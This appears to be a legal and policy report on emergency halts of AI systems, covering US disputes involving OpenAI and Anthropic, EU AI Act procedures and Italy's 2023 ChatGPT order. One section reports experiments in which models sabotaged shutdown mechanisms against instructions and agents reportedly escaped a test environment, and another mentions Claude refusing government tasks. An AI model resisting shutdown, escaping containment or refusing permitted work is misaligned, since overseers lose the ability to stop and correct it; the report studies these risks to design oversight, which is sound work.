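Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. He found no continuity law or AI law that requires this. The duty would be expensive, since staff would have to keep practising work they normally leave to the model. But a model can also fail because of a cyberattack or a software fault, so the preparation would be useful even if no official ordered a halt.

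In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that larger companies do not always know when suppliers have turned on AI functions in their software. Such a company might discover how much it depends on AI only when the model stops.

Users need to know what has stopped, how long the halt may last, and how to retrieve their work. Advance warning gives them time to switch to another system, but it may also alert criminals to a flaw they can still exploit. An official could warn essential users confidentially a few hours ahead and tell everyone else when the halt begins. That was hardly possible in June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its public model down, according to a news report that Perez cites.

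The order should require the developer to keep a copy of the halted version, the system's logs and the instructions the system received. But those records can include private conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's outputs as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive", and Wang answered that the data would not become public and the order was not permanent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

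Judge Sidney Stein left her order in place the next month. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users would probably want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true, but the order also covered people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A halt order should preserve only the records relevant to the alleged danger, if engineers can separate them. It should also limit who can read those records and set a date for deleting them.

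### One suspended account

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a San Francisco judge made a very narrow order, which kept one man locked out of ChatGPT. A woman suing as Jane Doe says the chatbot fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. Her lawyers made these allegations in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026):

- After months of heavy use, the man believed he had cured sleep apnea. ChatGPT told him he was a "level 10 in sanity" and generated dozens of false psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts.
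- In August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologised to him.
- Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no sign that it did anything.
- He left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat. In January 2026, he was arrested and charged with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to transfer him.

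Doe asked the court to order OpenAI to cut him off from all its products and prevent him from opening new accounts. She also wanted OpenAI to warn the police and other possible victims of any threat, give her his chat logs, and tell her if he tried to return.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before Doe sued. The suspension order therefore mainly stopped the company from changing its mind again. There seems to be no public report of what the court decided on 6 May.

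Before the judge ruled, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech, raised a constitutional objection in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, published on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He pointed out that Doe's lawyers argued that the order would cause OpenAI little hardship, but never discussed the user's right to create speech with ChatGPT. The First Amendment protects free speech from the government, so it applies when a court orders OpenAI to ban a customer, but does not stop OpenAI from banning one on its own.

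OpenAI raised this point at the hearing, according to Volokh's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The company relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off many social media sites. As far as Volokh knew, the judge did not discuss the user's rights. Volokh accepted that such an order might be justified in an emergency, especially if a court had found that the user had committed a crime and was seriously ill. But he doubted that a judge could impose it without hearing from the user.

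The application shows why the user's side matters. It cites a chat called "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence that the man was planning violence. After reading the exhibits, Volokh guessed that the title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The man, or a lawyer for him, might have quickly explained what the title meant. The judge might still have made the order because of the threats and a chat called "Violence list expansion", but he would have had more accurate information.

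Even for a very narrow order, therefore, the court needs to hear the absent user's side. The customer loses the whole service, while OpenAI loses almost nothing when it loses one customer and so has little reason to fight hard for him, although it did raise the argument here. The court could not safely have waited weeks to hear from this man, because he had just left custody and Doe feared for her life. But it could have appointed a lawyer to argue his side that day, notified him of the order, and let him ask for changes within a few days instead of after 23 days.

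Disclosing the chat logs required more caution than suspending the account because, unlike a suspension, disclosure can't be reversed. The logs might have shown Doe's lawyers the man's medical history or secrets about other people. But Doe also urgently needed to know about any threats. A court-appointed reviewer could have read the logs first and passed on whatever concerned her safety or her case.

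When a halt affects millions of users, a court cannot hear them all. It could hear a few representatives, such as a hospital association and a group of small businesses, and let anyone with an unusual loss apply in writing for an exemption. If there is no time even for that, these users should be able to speak at the first review.

### Systems that get around partial measures

Some agents may find a way around anything short of a full shutdown. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Containment has also failed outside such experiments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the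 weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

This risk can change which order is best. Suppose the payment agent has a 50 percent chance of getting around the payment block. If the flaw is real, the narrow order would then avert only $4.5 billion on average, and a full halt would avert another $5.5 billion for an extra $504 million. The break-even probability that the flaw is real falls from about 34 percent to about 8 percent (504 ÷ 6,004). The judge, who puts the probability of a real flaw at 15 percent, should now order a full halt.

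But a judge should not assume that every agent will resist. Perez cites a test in which models given realistic, harmless scenarios misbehaved to avoid shutdown only about 16 percent of the time. He also points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so engineers can stop an agent by cancelling a password or cutting a connection that the agent does not control. That is much more reliable than telling the model to stop. In the Schlatter experiment, most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

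Even a full shutdown of the developer's service may not stop an agent that has moved to another company's servers. It would be better for the developer to prepare several measures in advance, rehearse them, and keep their controls out of the agent's reach. The developer would then know, for instance, that it can disable payments in two minutes and roll back the model in an hour. Bhargava told TechTarget that these functions are costly to build and that existing systems may not have them. Without them, an official who needs to act within minutes may have to order a full shutdown.

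An order can start narrow and state in advance what will make it wider. For example, a judge could cut off the agent's access to payments, require the bank to watch for attempts to pay by other routes, and require a full shutdown as soon as the bank detects one. Starting narrow would be reckless if the first successful attempt could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the official should shut the whole system down first and then restore the safe uses one at a time.

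## Who may order a halt, and protection against political use

American law does not settle who decides whether to cut off one function of an AI system or shut down the whole system. Perez points out that Congress has created no general power to halt AI systems in operation, and that state AI laws instead require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Officials who want to act quickly therefore rely on powers created for other purposes. In 2026, the US government used such powers against Anthropic twice. In the first dispute, one court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and another court disagreed.

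### Four possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, before the halt | Hours to months | Depends on the parties' experts | Strong | Public reasons and appeals |
| Independent agency | Hours to days | Strong if it employs engineers | Good if nobody can dismiss its head over a decision | Courts and legislators, afterwards |
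| Minister or cabinet secretary | Minutes to hours | Depends on advisers | Weak | Legislature and voters |
| Several officials who must agree | As fast as the slowest | Can combine several fields | Good only if they answer to different people | Each can blame the others |

Federal judges keep their jobs whatever they decide, so they have the least to gain from a halt. But they cannot start a case themselves, so an official or a private party has to notice the danger and apply for an order. The judge then relies on the two sides to explain the technology.

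An agency can employ the engineers who run the tests, and it can act before anyone files a lawsuit, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX. But if a president can dismiss its head for refusing to order a halt, it is no more independent than a ministry. An agency also deals with the same few companies for years, and some of its staff may hope to work for them, which could make it slow to halt a large developer.

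A minister can order a halt faster than a judge or regulator and may have intelligence that no regulator sees. Voters can also remove the minister's government, but an election two years later does little for a company that has already lost its customers, and voters may enjoy seeing an unpopular company punished. Ministers also have more reasons than a judge or regulator to misuse a halt, because they buy AI, negotiate with the companies that make it and face public criticism from those companies.

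Requiring several officials to agree makes misuse harder, but it can also block justified halts. Suppose each of three officials would approve 90 percent of justified halts and 20 percent of unjustified ones, and they decide independently. If all three must agree, they approve 73 percent of justified halts and fewer than 1 percent of unjustified ones. If two votes are enough, the figures are 97 percent and 10 percent. A two-vote rule therefore does better than a single official on both counts, while unanimity blocks more than a quarter of justified halts. If two of the officials follow the third, the results are the same as for one official acting alone.

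An agency is therefore the best choice to issue the short first order, and a court should approve anything longer. A minister could ask the agency to act. If only the intelligence services know about the danger, the minister might need to order a halt directly, but the halt should end within a day or two unless the agency or a judge confirms it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first action against Anthropic grew out of a contract negotiation. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used the company's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms of use prohibited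 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations go ahead.

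On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

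At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some departments six months to phase it out, and called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label online and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Under that rule, a company that used Claude to answer customers' questions could not have worked for the military.

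Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the company received two letters the next day. One relied on section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from the department's national-security computer systems. The other relied on section 4713 of the procurement laws, which gives agency heads a similar power over information technology.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, made the government's case in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are hard to inspect and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. In later sworn statements, he said that Anthropic's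 leaders had told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander has good reason to object to that arrangement, regardless of the merits of the two restrictions.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he didn't know. According to S&P Global, Judge Rita Lin said the government's actions did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern".

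The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) said that the department was free to stop buying Claude, but that the government had gone much further and appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the department had ignored a requirement to consider milder measures. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled.

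The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required Anthropic to post a $100 bond. The small amount was reasonable because the department could still replace Claude with another product, so a mistaken injunction would have done it little harm. The court also delayed the order's effect for seven days, which gave the government time to appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

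### Two courts, two statutes

Lin's injunction covered the designation under section 3252, but only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review the one under section 4713. On 8 April, the court refused to suspend that second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

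On 27 August, Lin issued her final decision without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. By then the government's case had changed. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. But the company showed that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

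Lin thought the government had made up its security case after the fact. Michael's memo was dated the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority.

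Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on facts that Lin had found unimportant, namely that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users and that the quarrel over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards.

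The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier is not an adversary for openly insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will do so, or will "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, and changing the definition would not have resolved that disagreement.

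*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening the idea of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

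The company has therefore won under one statute and lost under the other, and the department can still exclude it under section 4713. The public could keep using Claude throughout, so neither designation was a halt. The D.C. Circuit's deference concerned what the military buys for itself, so it gives much weaker support to an official who wants to stop a company from selling to everyone else.

### The directive of 12 June

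The second action did stop sales to everybody else. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model used by selected cybersecurity teams. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. The reported 90-minute deadline for taking Fable down left almost no chance of reaching a judge first. The letter cited national-security authorities but gave no details of the danger. The government has not published it, and the public does not know exactly which law it relied on. Trump had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, but Perez notes that the order gave no legal basis for the directive.

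The bar applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. A company that ships machine parts can check the few foreign engineers who see its designs, but Anthropic would have had to verify the nationality of each of its hundreds of millions of users, as ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. The bar on employees may also have locked out engineers who could have helped with a repair.

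The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, but objected to this order on several grounds:

- The bypass was narrow. It amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and the demonstration found only a few minor flaws that people already knew about.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.
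- Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters and had found no method that defeated them broadly.
- No developer can yet block every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

These are the company's own claims, and the government has published no technical reply. But the government's case was stronger than its silence suggests. Anthropic itself had reserved the less restricted version for vetted defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Fable's filters were failing, anyone might have been able to get the same help. It would then have been far more useful to act three days after the release, before criminals had learned how to get past the filters, than after a month of argument. Publishing the evidence could also have taught them how.

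The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with its new filter against the bypass. This outcome fits both accounts. The government may have forced the company to repair a real weakness, or the company may have fixed a minor flaw to end an unjustified halt.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. With such checks, the next order of this kind could spare American users.

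### The two actions against the safeguards

The table separates the announcements of 27 February from the formal designation that followed, because officials took much more care over the second.

| Safeguard | Announcements of 27 February | Designation of 3 March | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated legal basis | Absent | Present | Partly present: export control, but the exact law is unknown |
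| Reasons | Present, but mostly about the company's attitude | Present in a four-page memo | Absent from the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Disclosed evidence | Absent | Present only after Anthropic sued | Partly present: shared orally with the company, not with the public |
| Prior or prompt review | None before; a judge intervened after 27 days | None before; 30 days to appeal to the department, then the courts | None before; any right to a later review is unknown |
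| Time limit | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| Narrowness | Absent | Partly present: defence systems only, but no discussion of milder measures | Partly present: two models, but everyone lost them |

The D.C. Circuit would judge the designation less harshly than Lin did, since it thought the company had received enough notice and explanation. But neither the announcements nor the designation had an end date. Requiring a formal process also helped narrow the restrictions. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but the formal letters did not include it, probably because no statute supported it.

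The June directive was procedurally weaker than the supply-chain memo but may have been better justified. It concerned a specific weakness in specific models, and the government lifted it once the company had a fix. The memo described a risk of sabotage for which Lin found no real evidence. But nobody can check the reasons for an unpublished order, so even a government with good reasons for a halt cannot show that the halt is justified.

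The directive may also have been harder to challenge in court than most agency decisions, though Anthropic did not face this problem because the halt ended before any court ruled on it. If the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, most of the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions did not apply. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it cannot challenge the order as arbitrary. Lin used arbitrariness as a separate ground against the supply-chain designation.

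### Limits on government, and the case for secrecy

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would limit the government as firmly as it would limit the companies. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that officials face few clear limits when they punish AI companies, and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. Both disputes support the claim about limits. The supply-chain case supports the claim about speech, because a company that expects to lose billions of dollars for criticising the military will probably keep quiet. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions discouraged open debate about the technology's dangers. Governments need that debate because company insiders are often the first to know when a model is unsafe.

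Limits on these powers can also do harm. An official who must publish evidence may reveal an informant or teach attackers a method, and one who must wait for a hearing may act too late. Courts are also poorly placed to second-guess military judgments in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit emphasised. Congress accepted part of this argument in section 4713, which normally requires an agency to notify a supplier before excluding it but lets the agency postpone the notice if national security urgently requires immediate action. The agency must then give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable.

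Urgency and secrecy justify less than officials tend to claim. Urgency can justify holding the hearing after the halt, but not skipping it, and secrecy can justify showing the evidence only to a judge and a cleared lawyer. The government must also show that the need for speed or secrecy is real. In the supply-chain case, the government cited a law that lets it limit disclosure, but Lin noted that it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy could not explain why the company had received no warning. The case for speed and secrecy was stronger for the June directive, but the government could still have told Anthropic in writing which law it was using and what would end the halt without helping attackers.

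### Rules against misuse

A halt statute should state what the power is for, such as preventing deaths or attacks on computer systems, and forbid its use for anything else. In the supply-chain litigation, the D.C. Circuit took the view that the department could exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term without violating the company's right to free speech. If the same reasoning applied to halts, an official could threaten to shut down a model unless its developer accepted the government's price or dropped a restriction. A statute could prevent this by expressly forbidding officials to use a halt, or the threat of one, to win a concession in a negotiation.

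American law already bans government retaliation for speech. Under the test Lin applied, a company must show three things: it engaged in protected speech, the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway, not merely that it could have. This suits emergency halts well, because the government can still halt a dangerous model when an official dislikes its maker, and a developer can't block a halt by criticising the government the day before. But the company needs evidence of motive, and few officials will announce theirs online as Trump and Hegseth did. A more careful official could hide a retaliatory motive by waiting a month and giving neutral reasons in a memo.

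Nobody who is negotiating with a developer should write the risk assessment for halting its model. This conflict-of-interest rule does not require anyone to prove a motive. The Pentagon's rules assigned the assessment to an intelligence official, which might have worked, and the rules for section 3252 also required a joint recommendation from two other senior officials. But all of these officials worked for Hegseth, who had already announced his decision. Approval from an official outside the department would have been a stronger check.

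The supply-chain case shows why it is useful to have officials record their reasons under oath, as proposed earlier. Lin could compare the memo of 2 March with the sworn statements of 17 and 24 March and see that the main justification had disappeared. If officials give their reasons only orally, as they largely did in June, a judge has no written record to compare.

Reports to the legislature are a weaker check than they appear. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters asserting, without explanation, that none were available, and Congress asked for nothing more. The requirement was still useful, because Lin treated the missing explanation as one reason the designation was unlawful. A halt statute should state explicitly that an order lapses if the committees do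 not receive a full report within, say, three days. A secret appendix could cover anything that might help attackers.

An inspector general can read internal emails and question officials, so the office has the best chance of discovering that a technical-looking halt was really a punishment. But investigations are slow. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported on the surveillance of Carter Page two and a half years after the last application. An inspector general is also only as independent as the president allows, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The office can deter officials who expect an honest investigation, but it cannot restart a halted model.

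These rules offer no protection if an official can avoid them by using another law. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and then used two supply-chain statutes at once, so the company's victory under one did not free it from the other. The Commerce Department turned to export controls three months later. NPR (2026) reported widespread confusion that week about the government's legal authority to suspend AI. A specific AI statute should therefore displace these powers, so that officials could halt a model's general release only under that statute and with its safeguards.

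The AI statute should displace other powers only within limits. The government should remain free to stop buying a product and to block the sale of a model to a hostile army. If the statute covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons but displaced every other power, nobody could act against a new danger. Legislators could keep the older powers for dangers that the statute does not cover, as long as any order under them is brief and a judge reviews it under the same rules.

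Congress passed an exclusivity clause in 1978, when it made its surveillance statutes the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration still wiretapped without the surveillance court's approval, arguing that Congress had permitted this by authorising military force. Most of the targets never knew, so they could not sue. The developer of a halted model knows at once, and can enforce an exclusivity clause if the statute names the powers it displaces and lets a judge suspend any order that relies on one of them.

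## Emergency halts under European, British and Asian law

Several Asian countries and the European Union have laws that let officials halt an AI system, so they have less need than the US government to use powers from other areas of law. Most of these laws are new, and officials have barely used them. Italy's data-protection authority issued the best-known halt in Europe, the 2023 order against ChatGPT.

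### How the EU AI Act stops a risky system

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey EU rules. Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act govern what these authorities do about an AI system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The main procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 79* and completed by Article 81, has five steps:

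- An authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act. There is no deadline for this.
- If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator (usually its developer or seller) to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
- If the operator does too little, the authority must impose provisional measures in its own country, such as a ban or a recall, and notify the Commission and the other member states.
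- The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.
- If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the operator. It must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the first state must lift its measure.

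Perez points out that the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers already use. An authority can therefore have a running system disabled. But it cannot use the stop button that the Act requires in high-risk systems, because only the person overseeing the system controls it.

The operator's right to be heard comes from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Before issuing an order, the authority must give the operator at least 10 working days to respond. It must state the exact grounds for the order and tell the operator how to challenge it. The authority can skip the hearing if the danger is too urgent to allow one, but must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The regulation does not define "promptly", and the authority reviews its own decision.

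In an ordinary case, the hearing and the longest correction period add up to 25 working days, so a dangerous system could keep running for five weeks after the authority finishes its evaluation. In an urgent case, the authority could skip the hearing and give the operator one day to act. Article 19 of the general regulation also requires authorities to ban or recall a product if nothing else would remove a serious risk. Even so, Article 79 is better suited to a faulty recruitment tool than to an agent that is already attacking hospitals.

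The rule on objections protects large companies better than small ones. Other states will probably look closely at a ban on a famous chatbot, but few will assign staff to review a ban on a start-up's scheduling tool. If nobody objects within three months, the ban on that tool counts as justified, even if no other authority has examined the evidence. The start-up can still sue in a national court.

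Articles 80, 82 and 83 cover special cases. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine a system that its developer has classified as not high-risk. Article 83 lets an authority restrict a system for persistent paperwork failures, such as a missing safety mark, but the response must be proportionate.

Article 82 is the most useful of these because it covers high-risk systems that comply with every rule but are still dangerous. The national authority can order the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. But the Commission has no deadline, and Perez notes that its approval does not oblige other countries to act. One country could therefore halt such a system while others kept using it.

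### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amends the AI Act to simplify how it takes effect. It leaves the steps in Article 79 largely unchanged but postpones most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

This delay weakens the halt procedure in Article 79. An authority can use the procedure only after finding that a system breaks the Act, and a system cannot break duties that do not yet apply. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, lists three targets for the procedure: high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach transparency rules. Until the postponed duties apply, authorities can use it mainly against the last two.

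The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can hire specialists that a small country could not afford. But the Commission itself would then decide whether to halt a system, instead of reviewing a national authority's decision, so the EU courts would be the only outside check.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

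Articles 79 to 83 apply to AI systems, which are finished products. For the general-purpose models these systems are built on, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model first, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand safety improvements only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. Oddly, it can demand withdrawal, which is far more drastic, whenever it considers the request "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still require a serious danger, because EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate.

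Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the riskiest models offers adequate safety measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The talks could produce a narrow solution within days, but a developer could also use them to stall, since the Act sets no deadline.

Article 94 gives the developer the same right to be heard as the operator of an AI system, with the same exception for urgency. Ten working days is a long time in this field, given that Anthropic's Fable model was back online within 19 days of the US government's order.

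The Commission calls its demand a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That may not be enough to make a large developer comply. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU. Withdrawing for a year would cost it $5 billion, but the fine for refusing would be at most $600 million. The company might prefer to pay the fine, unless it feared further fines or losing its European customers' trust.

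A developer could probably challenge the request in the EU's General Court, which can suspend a measure before ruling on it. Neither procedure provides compensation for a wrongful halt, so a developer seeking it would have to meet the EU's general test of a sufficiently serious breach, under which Schneider Electric recovered only part of its costs.

### Three-month orders under the GDPR

The GDPR has a much quicker procedure for data protection. A company with a European headquarters normally answers to the data-protection authority of the country where that headquarters is, so Ireland's authority supervises Meta and X. Under Article 66, another country's authority can act at once within its own territory in exceptional circumstances if people's rights need urgent protection. It must send its reasons to the other authorities, and its order can last at most three months.

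To get lasting measures, the authority can ask the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, for an urgent binding decision. The Board has two weeks to decide and votes by simple majority.

Two disputes with Meta show how this works. In May 2021, Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using data from German WhatsApp users for its own purposes. It asked the Board to make the ban permanent across Europe, but the Board found that Hamburg had not shown enough urgency or evidence. In August 2023, Norway, which also applies the GDPR, began a three-month ban on Meta's use of people's online behaviour to target advertising. An Oslo court refused to suspend the ban. In late October, a week before the Norwegian ban was due to end, the Board ordered an equivalent ban throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

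In both cases one authority acted quickly, and a different body decided what happened next. An AI law could use the same design. Its weakness is that the Board's members are all regulators, who may be too sympathetic to one another. The Board has also dealt only with personal data, and its members may know little about whether an AI agent can hack a bank.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data-protection authority signed an order that immediately barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Italy did not need Article 66 to stop ChatGPT because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so any national authority could deal with it directly. The president acted alone under a rule for urgent cases, and the order would have lapsed if the authority's full board had not ratified it at its next meeting, within 30 days.

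The authority gave four main reasons. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days earlier, a software fault had exposed the titles of some users' chats and some subscribers' payment details.

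The order did not mention switching off ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not run the service in Italy without processing Italians' data. It blocked Italian users within about a day and refunded subscribers.

OpenAI's executives met the authority by video on 5 April. On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. The company had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and offer ways to correct or erase false information. It also had to ask users to confirm their age and, by the end of September, introduce an age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it had gone offline.

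The authority handled the restart well. It told OpenAI early on what it had to do, and it let the service return before every long-term improvement was ready. Its decision to skip a hearing was much harder to justify. OpenAI had been collecting training data for years, so waiting two weeks to hear from the company would have done little extra harm. The risk to children was more pressing, but an order to add an age check would have dealt with much of it.

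The halt was also easy to get around. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 software developers on the coding site GitHub, comparing those in Italy with others in Europe. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose at the same time. The drop suggests that even a short halt can disrupt work, though code contributions are a rough measure of productivity.

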